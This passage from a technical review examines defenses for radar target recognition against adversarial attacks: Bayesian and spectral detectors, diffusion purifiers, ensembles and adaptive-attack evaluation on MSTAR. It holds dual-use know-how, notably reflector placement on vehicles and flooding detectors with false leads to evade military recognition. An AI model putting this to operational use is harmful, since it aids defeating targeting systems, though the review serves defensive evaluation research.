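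The experiments used Bayesian versions of A-ConvNet, AlexNet and a larger network related to A-ConvNet, with one, two or three scatterers on the vehicle. Each test set contained 500 clean and 500 attacked MSTAR images. The AUC was near 0.9 for all nine combinations of network and scatterer count. At an FPR of 0.1, the TPR ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and at an FPR of 0.2, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.92.

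The operator chooses the highest acceptable false positive rate (FPR). The program tries every uncertainty value from 50 clean and 50 attacked images as a threshold and keeps the one that detects the most attacks without exceeding that rate. An FPR of 0.1 on 50 clean images is five false alarms, and the estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points. The threshold was also set separately for each number of scatterers, which an operator would not know.

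A-ConvNet's accuracy was still 47.7% under attacks with one scatterer, so if the 500 attacked images were not chosen for success, almost half of them were still classified correctly. The detection rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of the energy detector, which cover only successful attacks.

After an alarm, the program draws a saliency map to show where the scatterers may be. It uses guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient from the output back to the pixels and keeps only positive contributions. The program averages the maps from the sampled networks, lowers the values of pixels where the maps disagree, and highlights the k pixels with the highest values. The table gives the percentage of scatterers located, as a range across the three networks.

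| Highlighted pixels | One scatterer | Two scatterers | Three scatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55–74 | 34–51 | 24–36 |
| 50 | 81–91 | 64–78 | 55–67 |
| 100 | 89–94 | 77–86 | 69–80 |

The 69 to 94% in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it appears, because 100 pixels could cover a sixth of a T-72's hull. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* does not define how much of a scatterer the map must cover to count as locating it. If one pixel of a 3×3 scatterer is enough, 100 pixels placed at random on the hull would locate about 80% of scatterers. Ten random pixels would locate only about 14%, so the top row is better evidence that the map locates scatterers better than chance.

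The map also highlights k pixels in every image, attacked or not. After a false alarm, it marks the vehicle's own strong echoes, so the operator sees much the same picture as after a real attack. The map does not help against PGD, because that attack spreads its changes over the whole image.

### Frequency spectra and a second classifier

*A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2024) combines two simple tests. The first uses a Fourier transform to compute the image's spatial frequency spectrum, then calculates the spectrum's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). This ratio separated 100 clean images from their attacked versions, whereas the same ratio calculated from the pixels was nearly the same for clean and attacked images. An image that passes a threshold on the spectrum's ratio goes to the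 second test, which runs an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one and flags the image if their predictions differ.

On equal numbers of clean and attacked MSTAR images, the combined detector was 95.7 to 97.8% accurate. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and SPSA (a query attack), with perturbation budgets of about 5/255 to 6/255. Three detectors designed for photographs, one of them Bayesian, scored between 71% and 87%. On Sentinel-1 satellite images of 20 scene types, the two-step detector scored at least 98.2%.

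These accuracies cover both clean and attacked images, and the study reports no false positive rate. It reports that the spectrum test alone has an accuracy of about 50% on MSTAR, which is no better than guessing. The combined detector could not then be right 96% of the time, because a clean image that the spectrum test flags never reaches the two classifiers. The 50% may instead be the share of attacked images that the test detects.

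The spectrum test also works much less well on some vehicles than on others. Against PGD attacks on ResNet18 with the same budget, it caught 99% of attacked BTR-70s but only 30% of attacked D7 bulldozers. The coefficient of variation evidently depends on the vehicle as well as on the attack, so a fixed threshold may also flag many clean images of some vehicles. Wang, Zhang and Chen consider the test's dependence on a threshold a weakness and plan to replace the threshold with a trained classifier.

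A detector that compares an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one has a more predictable false alarm rate, because the two also disagree when the adversarially trained one misclassifies a clean image that the ordinary one gets right. PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Xu and colleagues' ResNet18 by 11.5 points, so it and the ordinary version would disagree on at least 11.5% of clean images. Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget would cause fewer false alarms, but the detector would probably also catch fewer attacks.

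The method will probably work less well against reflectors. Adversarial training on PGD examples barely protected A-ConvNet from added scatterers, so both classifiers may mislabel such an image. The method would then flag the image only if the two wrong labels differed.

### Feature attribution and DoFA

An attack can also change how a network's output depends on the parts of the image. *ML-LOO* (2019), a detector for photographs, measures this dependence by leaving out one part at a time. As *Segmentation Fault* (2021) describes it, the detector blacks out one pixel, runs the network, and records how much the output and a selection of hidden nodes change. It repeats this for every pixel, then computes the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) of the changes at each node. This range tends to be wider for attacked images than for clean ones.

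This is slow because the network must run once for every pixel, or 7,744 times for an 88×88 image. Even at 0.44 ms per run, the speed of Wickramasinghe and colleagues' pruned Attn-CNN, that takes 3.4 seconds. Speckle is another difficulty because it makes the brightness of a single pixel partly random.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *DoFA* (Dual-objective Feature Attribution), black out blocks instead of single pixels. An 8×8 block that moves across an 88×88 image in steps of eight pixels needs 121 runs, or about 0.05 seconds at the same speed. With steps of four pixels, it needs 441. Large blocks save time but may hide fine differences in the attributions, and the best compromise depends on the images and the network.

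DoFA therefore uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, to search for good settings. The search varies the block size, the step, the padding at the image edges and the number of network layers from which DoFA takes values. For each combination, a logistic regression model learns to separate clean from attacked images. The search favors settings that give this model a higher AUC and require fewer altered copies per image. As with BLTOO-MFFL, the user can then choose among the best trade-offs.

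On FUSAR-Ship, DoFA had a higher AUC than the existing method under five attacks and needed fewer altered copies. Fewer copies should make detection faster, since the network has to run on each one. The abstract gives no AUC values or running times, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

Block attributions may or may not reveal a reflector. Blacking out the block that contains it might restore the right answer, which would be a very clear sign. But the interquartile range leaves out the highest quarter of the values, and a reflector might affect only one to four of the 121 blocks, so a detector for reflectors should probably also use the largest attribution.

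### Classifiers built to expose unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers assign every image to one of their known classes, even an image that fits none of them. *Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) proposed the competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL) to lower the confidence in such cases. COOL gives each class ω outputs instead of one. During training, each output of the correct class has a target of 1/ω. All the outputs compete through the softmax function, so one can rise only if others fall. At test time, the classifier multiplies the outputs of each class together and scales the product by ω^ω.

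With ω = 2, two outputs of 0.5 give a confidence of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum but give only 0.36. Training pushes the outputs of a class to be equal near its training images, but nothing keeps them equal elsewhere, so the product falls there.

Wagner, Panati and Brüggenwirth (*Fool the COOL*, 2021) applied this layer to SAR target recognition and tested it by running DeepFool on the training images of MSTAR-type classifiers. They point out that the layer's confidence varies more than softmax confidence, which helps an operator who wants to reject doubtful images. However, DeepFool is an easy attack for such a layer because it stops just past the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low anyway. An attack that goes further would be a harder test.

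Evidence from handwritten digits is mixed. Kardan and Stanley used artificial images that resemble no digit but that an attack had tuned to produce a confident answer. These fooled an ordinary network every time and a COOL network 47% of the time. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) later reported 56.5% for COOL, and 95.5% with a different training setup, slightly more than the 91% for an ordinary network. When the attack targeted COOL's final confidence directly, it never succeeded. A direct attack should do better than an indirect one, so this failure looks more like the result of poor gradients than real resistance.

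Another approach trains the classifier so that existing detectors work better on it. One of the three detectors in the review by Gao and colleagues does this by adding a contrastive loss to the cross-entropy loss. The added loss should pull images of the same class together in feature space and so make attacked images easier to detect with a distance-based score such as Mahalanobis. The tests used a ResNet on MSTAR and the same four pixel attacks as the tests of the energy detector.

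Some recent radar research addresses the broader problem of unfamiliar inputs. *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets* (2025) aims to reject targets from classes missing from the training data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, lists this task and uncertainty measurement as future work. Outside radar, *AdvScan* (2026) looks for adversarial examples by monitoring the power the hardware draws while the network runs.

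### How often an alarm is right

All the radar tests with a stated mix used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In that mix, a detector with a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.1 is right in 90% of its alarms. In actual use, attacks would probably be rare, and that changes the result completely. If a share π of all images is attacked, the probability that a flagged image is really an attack is

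P = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are attacked. The detector flags 86 of the 100 attacked images, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 86 of the 1,076 alarms, or 8%, are correct. The table shows other settings for the same 10,000 images.

| TPR | FPR | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 1,056 | 6% |
| 0.86 | 0.10 | 1,076 | 8% |
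| 0.92 | 0.20 | 2,072 | 4% |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 595 | 17% |
| 0.86 | 0.01 | 185 | 46% |

Catching more attacks hardly makes the alarms more reliable. The fourth row shows the best possible result for the energy detector at the threshold that Zhang, Gao and colleagues chose, and five out of six alarms are still false. Reducing the FPR helps far more, but for half of the alarms to be right at a TPR of 0.86, the FPR would have to be below 0.9%, or about four of the 500 clean images in the Bayesian tests. Fifty clean images are too few to set a threshold that precisely.

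For the same reason, an operator learns little from an accuracy such as the 97.8% that Wang, Zhang and Chen report. If all the errors were false alarms, the FPR would be 4.4%, and with 1% of images attacked, only 19% of the alarms would be correct, whereas every alarm would be correct if all the errors were missed attacks.

The share of attacked images also depends on the situation. Near an enemy unit known to use reflectors, it might be 10%, and about half of the alarms would then be right. In the original example, if an image raises no alarm, the probability that it is an attack falls from 1% to 0.16%.

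### What an operator can do with a flagged image

The simplest response to a flagged image is to discard the classifier's answer. With the figures above, this prevents at most 86 wrong identifications but also discards 990 answers for clean images, most of them probably right. It is worthwhile only if a wrong identification is at least 11 times as harmful as a missing one. That may well be true when the answer could lead to an attack on a vehicle, but it is less likely when an analyst is counting trucks.

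An operator can also examine the image, with or without a saliency map, but people find SAR images hard to read and may stop looking carefully after a series of false alarms. An alarm also does not show what caused it, since an unknown type of vehicle or a familiar one with a new fuel drum could produce the same uncertainty as an adversarial scatterer.

Sending flagged images to a slower, more robust classifier seems more promising. The detector flags about 11% of the images, so a method that is too slow for all of them may be fast enough for these. The ten-view redrawing of Brignac and colleagues is one candidate. Nobody seems to have tested such a combination on radar images. The 14 attacks that the detector misses would also never reach the second classifier.

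A second image from another direction can also help. An attack that depends on a sharply directional dihedral reflector would probably fail in the second image, but a trihedral reflector would still be bright. A second alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 8% to 43% if the detector's errors on the two images were independent. They probably are not, because an unusual but harmless vehicle is likely to trigger the detector both times.

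Attackers can also benefit from alarms. A crew that only wants to avoid recognition succeeds if the image of its vehicle is flagged and left unidentified. Reflectors on worthless objects could add hundreds of false leads to the flagged images. An attacker who instead wants a confident wrong answer without an alarm would have to design a perturbation that also keeps the detector's score low.

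## Tests by attackers who know the defense

Most of the results so far for filters, purifiers and detectors come from attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the defense can look for a perturbation that also gets past it. Researchers have run many such adaptive tests on defenses for photographs, and robust accuracy usually fell sharply, sometimes to zero. For radar images, they seem to have tested only adversarially trained classifiers this way.

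### Attacking the whole system

Let P be the processing that the defender puts in front of the classifier F. The system's answer to an altered image is F(P(x + δ)), so a fair test looks for

max L(P(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Many tests instead use only a transfer attack, choosing δ to maximize L(x + δ, y), the loss of the undefended classifier, and then applying P to the resulting image.

The linear classifier used earlier shows how much an attacker can gain by accounting for the filter. Suppose all 7,744 weights have magnitude 0.01, their signs vary at random from pixel to pixel, and P replaces each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighborhood. Without the filter, a budget of 4/255 shifts the score by 1.2. If the attacker ignores the filter, the changes to neighboring pixels mostly cancel, and only a ninth of the shift remains, about 0.13. An attacker who includes the filter uses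 the averaged weights and shifts the score by 0.33. The filter still helps, but it removes 73% of the shift rather than the 89% measured in the weaker test.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the defense exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all the defense's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defense and how it was trained, but not the trained parameters, and has to build a substitute from similar data. Limited knowledge seems realistic for radar, because MSTAR and the papers that describe the defenses are public.

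### Gradient masking and its signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe several signs of gradient masking, in which a defense hides useful gradients from the attack but leaves the errors in place:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative attack with the same budget.
- A transfer or query attack does better than a white-box attack, which has strictly more information.
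- Random search within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy stays well above chance however large the budget becomes. With a budget of half the brightness scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can really withstand this.

A defense can show none of these signs and still be weak. DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, kept 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' gradient attack. *DiffAttack* reports about 83% under Square and SPSA, two attacks that need no gradients. The gradient attack was stronger, as it should be, but later attacks with better gradients still reduced accuracy to well below 50%.

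### Missing gradients, randomness and alarms

Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient, such as a threshold or JPEG compression. The evaluator runs the real step to get the system's output, but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simplest approximation returns the image unchanged.

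According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which approximates a defense's gradients, works fairly well for mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression, which change a clean image only slightly. It works much less well for diffusion purifiers, which regenerate the image. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), Du, Hill and Cai found that the accuracy of DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, was 86.1% under BPDA and 41.8% under the same kind of attack with exact gradients. A BPDA result is therefore decent evidence about a speckle filter but poor evidence about a purifier. It is probably also poor evidence about scattering-center extraction, which discards most of the image.

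A random step in a defense complicates testing in two ways. First, the gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise, so the evaluator averages gradients over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Second, the outcome varies between runs, so the robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts errors. Suppose that purifying an attacked image leads to a wrong label in 20% of runs. A test with one run then has a 20% chance of counting the image as an error. That chance rises to 89% if the attacker gets ten tries and needs one success, and falls below 1% if the defender takes a majority vote over ten runs.

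When a classifier has a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the input and the detector raises no alarm. Carlini and Wagner attack both at once by treating "adversarial" as one more class, which combines the classifier and detector into a single network. One detector they rebuilt caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker accounted for it, every attack succeeded, and the average perturbation grew only from a Euclidean length of 2.05 to 2.31. They also warn that the most obvious way to combine the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector often makes a detector look much stronger than it is, so an adaptive attack may fail only because it is badly designed.

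### The record on photographs

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks that did not account for the detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single conference, most of which altered the input or added randomness. Seven had masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

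By 2020, designers had begun to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen such defenses they examined. The designers' attacks had often been complicated and aimed at the wrong part of the defense, and simpler attacks tailored to each defense worked better. Withstanding its designers' adaptive attack therefore does not prove that a defense works, although it is much better evidence than no adaptive test.

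### Diffusion purifiers after five rounds of attack

Diffusion purifiers resisted attacks for longer, mainly because their gradients are hard to compute. One purification runs a large network up to hundreds of times, and computing gradients the ordinary way means keeping every intermediate result in memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backward in time, but numerical errors make its gradients inexact.

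*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaces the long chain of denoising steps with a shorter one that removes the same total amount of noise, then computes gradients directly through the shorter chain. *DiffAttack* stores the intermediate images and recomputes one segment of the chain at a time. It also adds a loss that increases the error in the purifier's intermediate images. Du and colleagues use the same storage method with an ordinary classification loss. Their approach takes about twice as long as a standard gradient computation but keeps memory use constant.

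In *DiffBreak* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in all earlier implementations of this idea. In some, rounding caused the diffusion model to use slightly different time steps in the backward pass than in the forward pass. They corrected these errors and averaged over more runs.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The earlier figures come from attacks that used approximate or incomplete gradients. GDMP and the DDPM purifier are closely related to DiffPure. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide denoising.

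| Purifier | Earlier figure | Lee and Kim | *DiffAttack* | Du and colleagues | Kassis and colleagues, majority vote | Kassis and colleagues, any run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.6 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 42.8 | 39.5 | 17.2 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 | – | – | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| DDPM purifier | 75.0 | – | 54.7 | 35.3 | – | – |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.7 | – | – | – | 25.8 | 2.7 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier for the first two purifiers than for MimicDiffusion, and they counted ten runs per image for those two but 128 for MimicDiffusion. Their test set had only 256 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

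Results also depend heavily on how the evaluator scores an attack. When Du and colleagues generated images with *DiffAttack* and purified each finished image 50 times, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.6% instead of 46.9%. They argue that the original test overstated the attack's strength because it counted an attack as successful as soon as the defense failed in one random run. Kassis and colleagues object that single-run tests understate the threat, since an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one failure. Both are right about their own setting. A radar operator can purify an image as often as time allows and take a vote, while a vehicle crew cannot resubmit anything, so majority voting seems the appropriate measure in that setting. An intruder who can alter image files and watch the results is closer to the attacker Kassis and colleagues describe.

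Kassis and colleagues also explain why purification fails in principle. The diffusion model used as the purifier is a neural network with errors, and an attacker who computes gradients through the whole system can exploit those errors to make the purifier produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. The usual argument for purification, that a diffusion model pulls any input toward natural images, overlooks this. If this explanation is right, the attack needs no special additions, and with correct gradients the extra loss from *DiffAttack* brought no improvement against DiffPure.

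MimicDiffusion is the most relevant case for radar. Its designers' attack had almost no useful gradient because it could not follow the path by which the input guides the denoising, so the 92.7% was an artifact. The radar defense of Brignac and colleagues also uses the attacked image only as a guide, and its tests left out the generative model. The defense may not fail in the same way, but this is a good reason not to rely on its 85.6% under three scatterers yet.

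All the attacks in the table change pixels more or less independently. Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth, low-frequency changes, which purification noise does not easily hide, and limited them by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a norm. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% even with majority voting over 128 runs, and to 0.8% when the classifier behind it was adversarially trained. This agrees with the filter results on MSTAR, where a smooth perturbation survived best among the pixel attacks. However, the similarity measure is based on photographs, and nobody knows what a comparable limit for radar images would be.

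Newer purifiers do better in their own papers' tests. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under the low-frequency attack and substantially higher accuracy for its own method. *PurSAMERE* (2026) fixes the random numbers so that attacker and defender run the same computation, and reports 69.1% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier result. However, the attack was BPDA, which can be far too weak, as the DiffPure results show. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses a stricter test, with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 runs per step. It notes that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses. Lee and Kim had already found this in tests where DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD with averaging over runs.

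A defense can even make a classifier less robust without its designers noticing. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, which adds a stabilizing differential equation to a classifier. The classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 53.7%. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.8% when the attack's gradients were computed with the adjoint method, but with exact gradients the accuracy was 49.3%.

### What the radar tests covered

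The table below lists the main defense families and the strongest attack that the designers or testers of each ran on SAR images. The one defense not mentioned earlier, from Oveis, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) in *Entropy-Based Bayesian Model Averaging for Enhancing Classification Resilience Against Adversarial Perturbations*, combines several networks into an ensemble. Unless otherwise noted, outcomes are accuracies on attacked MSTAR images.

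| Defense | Strongest attack | Did the attacker account for the defense? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, budget 1/255 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | White-box PGD, L2 budget 0.3 | Yes | 51–62% |
| PGD training, budget 8/255 (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | White-box PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Yes, for the 32-bit networks | 75–84% |
| Adversarial training without labels (Xu and colleagues) | PGD on the ordinary classifier, 16/255 | No | 61% |
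| Scatterer training (Peng and colleagues) | Full search, three scatterers | Apparently yes | 46% |
| Training on both threats (*FACTUAL*) | Mixture of PGD and scatterers | Unclear | 94% |
| Median filter (Peng and colleagues) | Three scatterers | No | 37% |
| Redrawing from ten views (Brignac and colleagues) | Three on-target scatterers | No | 86% |
| Scattering-guided autoencoder (SGCIF-VAE) | Unspecified "stronger" perturbations | Unclear | Over 60% |
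| Scattering-center attention and alignment (PIHA, ERFA) | None | – | – |
| Energy detector (Zhang, Gao and colleagues) | BIM, DeepFool and C&W on the classifier | No | Weak against BIM over the whole image |
| Bayesian detector (*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*) | One to three on-target scatterers | No | Flags 66–86% at a 10% false positive rate |
| Two-step detector (Wang, Zhang and Chen) | FGSM, PGD and SPSA on the classifier | Apparently not | 96–98% of clean and attacked images sorted correctly |
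| Ensemble (Oveis and colleagues) | FGSM on a different network | No | Better than its member networks |

We found no adaptive tests of speckle filters, generative purifiers, scattering-center classifiers, detectors or ensembles on SAR images. One possible exception is the input defense in the review by Gao and colleagues, which was tested against two query attacks, but the review does not show whether the testers ran them on the whole system.

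The last column is not a fair ranking of the defenses, because several of the highest figures come from tests in which the attacker ignored the defense. Adversarial training looks mediocre partly because it is the only family that researchers have attacked properly. Earlier work on photographs suggests that the order would change if all the defenses faced the same kind of attacker.

Some of these defenses would be easy to test properly. A Gaussian filter has an ordinary gradient, and the energy detector's score is a smooth function of the classifier's outputs, so an attack could lower the energy while it changes the label. BIM already seems to do this by accident. An attack on the Bayesian detector would have to average over sampled networks, which multiplies the computation but raises no new problem. An attack on redrawing would take the most computation, because every step would have to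 run through the generative model for several views and several draws of noise.

### An ensemble tested with another network's perturbations

Oveis and colleagues presented a reasonable ensemble defense at a conference of the radio science union URSI, but their test of it was weak. They took four networks pretrained on photographs (MobileNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and fine-tuned each on clean MSTAR images. For each image, they compute the entropy H of each network's class probabilities and weight the network in proportion to exp(−H), so confident networks count for more than uncertain ones.

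The attacked images came from running FGSM on a fifth network, a simple CNN trained for this purpose and not part of the ensemble. With a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), the attack cut this network's accuracy on the 2,425 test images from 97% to 46%. On the same images, all four fine-tuned networks lost less accuracy than the simple CNN, and the ensemble did better than any of them. The paper plots the ensemble's accuracy as a curve but doesn't give the numbers.

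Oveis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple CNN suffers most because the attack was made for it. The comparison between the CNN and the ensemble therefore mainly measures how poorly a one-step perturbation transfers. Any other network would have had the same advantage, with or without a defense. Comparing the ensemble with its own members is fairer, since none of them was the target, and suggests that averaging helps against transferred perturbations. This offers some protection against an opponent who has only a crude substitute network. But an opponent could also fine-tune a public VGG16 on MSTAR to get a substitute very close to one of the members.

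The weighting rule might even make an adaptive attack easier, because it treats confidence as a sign of correctness, and adversarial examples often make a network confident in the wrong class. Suppose an attack makes one network assign 99% probability to the wrong class, while the other three still assign 70% to the right class and 30% to the wrong one. A plain average gives the right class 53% and the wrong class 47%. With entropy weights, the attacked network counts for 36% of the total instead of 25%, and the wrong class wins with 55%.

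An adaptive test would be fairly easy to run. Softmax, entropy and the weights are all smooth functions, so PGD can use the ensemble's gradients directly. Running PGD on the whole system would take about as much computation as running it on the four networks one after another.

### Six defense strategies in the Journal of Radars

Attack papers also test defenses, usually to show that the attack still works against them. Su, Quan and colleagues (2025) look for the best compromise between fooling the classifier and keeping the change inconspicuous in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Journal of Radars, April 2026 issue). The attacker and the target each get about half of the MSTAR images, and the attack is developed on a group of substitute networks, then transferred to the target. At the chosen compromise, with a perturbation factor of 0.031 (about 8/255 if it is on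 the usual scale from 0 to 1), the target classifier's accuracy is 28.8%.

They report that the attack remains effective under six defense strategies, with accuracies between 19.9% and 28.8%. The strategies are named after attacks: FGSM, three iterative variants of it, PGD and variance tuning. The names suggest that each defense is a network adversarially trained on examples from that attack. If so, the result would be evidence against adversarial training. By comparison, the PGD-trained networks of Xu and colleagues and of Wickramasinghe and colleagues kept about 75% accuracy or more on MSTAR under perturbations of 8/255.

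Su and colleagues list a different perturbation factor for each strategy, and accuracy falls steadily as the factor rises, from 28.8% at 0.0310 to 19.9% at 0.0369, so the strength of the attack alone could explain the whole pattern. Two of the six rows also exactly match rows in another of their tables, which compares object detectors used to find the point where the perturbation becomes noticeable. One of these is the compromise already described, for which the paper mentions no defense. The six rows may therefore describe six points on one trade-off curve rather than six defended classifiers. Even if they do describe defended classifiers, the attack was not adapted to the defenses, and without a fixed budget the results cannot show which defense is best and are too ambiguous to count against adversarial training.

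### A minimum test for a new SAR defense

The studies above suggest steps a designer should take before calling a SAR defense robust. Most are practical, since a few hundred test images are enough to measure accuracy to within a few percentage points.

1. State the attacker's budget and knowledge, and report accuracy on clean images with the defense switched on.
2. Run a white-box PGD attack on the complete system, with exact gradients wherever memory allows and a tested approximation elsewhere. Give the results for several budgets, and check that accuracy falls to chance at a very large one.
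3. Run a scatterer search on the complete system as well, with the scatterers restricted to the vehicle. The attack by Lemeire and colleagues is a useful addition because its difficulty can be varied. Against an undefended classifier, its fooling rate was 99.2% when the attacker knew the viewing angles and 37.0% when the attacker had only training images 90° apart.
4. Include one smooth perturbation and one attack that uses no gradients. Smooth changes defeated diffusion purifiers that had partly withstood the others, and an attack without gradients can expose masking.
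5. For a random defense, average gradients over at least 20 runs, purify each finished image many times, and report both the majority vote and the share of images on which any run fails.
6. For a detector, fix the false positive rate and count the images that get a wrong label without an alarm, after an attack that tries to achieve both.
7. Attack an adversarially trained network of similar size with the same methods and budgets. On MSTAR, 75 to 84% under PGD at 8/255 is the figure to beat, and a more elaborate defense that falls short of it needs some other advantage, such as resistance to reflectors.
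8. Report the union accuracy across all these attacks, since an opponent can choose whichever one works.

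## Whether the results carry over to other data and real radars

A defense that withstood every adaptive attack on MSTAR would still have been tested on only ten classes of vehicle on flat grassland, seen by one radar. With other data or radars, the classifier may lose cues that exist only in MSTAR, and real reflectors may behave differently from simulated ones.

### What the ground gives away

Lemeire and colleagues note that all MSTAR images of a class show the same physical scene from different angles. The patch of ground therefore correlates with the class almost as reliably as the vehicle does. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* notes that this background is the same in training and test images. The 2020 survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* calls the correlation a major deficiency. It adds that designers know all the test images in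 advance and can tune their methods to them, so it proposes a benchmark with secret labels.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the ground contributes. They divided each image into target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C, the surrounding ground), replaced regions with noise in every combination, and recorded the network's score v for the right class. The Shapley value of a region is the average amount it adds to the score, over all orders in which the three regions can be restored. For the clutter, this is

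φ(C) = ⅓ [v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(CT) − v(T)] + ⅙ [v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓ [v(CTS) − v(TS)]

where ∅ is the image with all three regions replaced. In A-ConvNet, clutter accounted for 36% of the total, the target for 45% and the shadow for 20%. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. For the four classes whose vehicles stood out least from the ground, the target's contribution in A-ConvNet was even negative.

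Brightness explains part of this, because the ratio of target brightness to ground brightness varies by class in the same way in the training and test sets. When Li, Yang and colleagues randomly rescaled the ground's brightness to remove this cue, the clutter's share fell, but networks with many parameters still used the ground's texture.

A larger data set may not solve the problem. ATRNet-STAR has 40 types of civilian vehicle, five scenes, four depression angles and two radar bands. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on that square alone. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

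| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, usual split | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

On new scenes, removing the background raises accuracy by eight points, so the background misleads the network there. The 63.3% is probably partly due to the random split, which can put nearly identical images of one vehicle in both the training and test sets. Pretraining on radar images didn't help either. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, reached 79.2% accuracy on MSTAR backgrounds alone.

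### Negative robustness

*SRAW-Attack* uses the term "negative robustness" for apparent robustness that comes from the background. It can easily mislead a tester. Suppose the vehicle adds 2.0 to the correct class's margin over the others and the ground adds 1.5. A reflector on the vehicle subtracts 3.0, leaving a margin of 0.5, so the classifier is still correct. At a new site where the ground favors no class, the margin is 2.0 without the reflector and −1.0 with it. The classifier therefore fails under attack at the new site, even though its robust accuracy at the old site and its clean accuracy at the new one both look fine.

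The study's own evidence that networks rely on the background is weak. It cites earlier work, including that of Li, Yang and colleagues, and shows a heat map in which the network's attention falls more on the background than on the vehicle, but it includes no test with the background removed. The study's warping attack had an average fooling rate of 78.6% over eight networks, compared with 74.1% for the next best attack. This success does not show which region the networks relied on, because the warp moves both the vehicle and the background, and loosening the limits on both regions generally made the attack stronger. The study also split MSTAR at random, which probably encourages networks to rely on the ground.

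PGD training reduced the warp's fooling rate against a ResNet from 81.7% to 63.0%, and PGD's from 79.1% to 48.3%. The warp may have kept more of its effect because the network still depended on the background. A simpler possible explanation is that the network was trained on additive perturbations, not on warps.

Shaya's controls give stronger reason for concern. A reflector on the vehicle changes almost nothing outside the blacked-out square, so the background-only network would keep its accuracy of about 73% on MSTAR under any number of on-target scatterers. Although that network would be useless for recognizing vehicles, its accuracy would be only about 12 points below the 85.6% that Brignac and colleagues report for their defense under three scatterers.

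The ground in the background doesn't seem to protect ordinary networks much. The undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 30.5% in the same test, so the false echoes usually outweighed any help from the background. The greater risk is that a defense, such as scatterer training, raises robust accuracy by making the network rely more on the ground.

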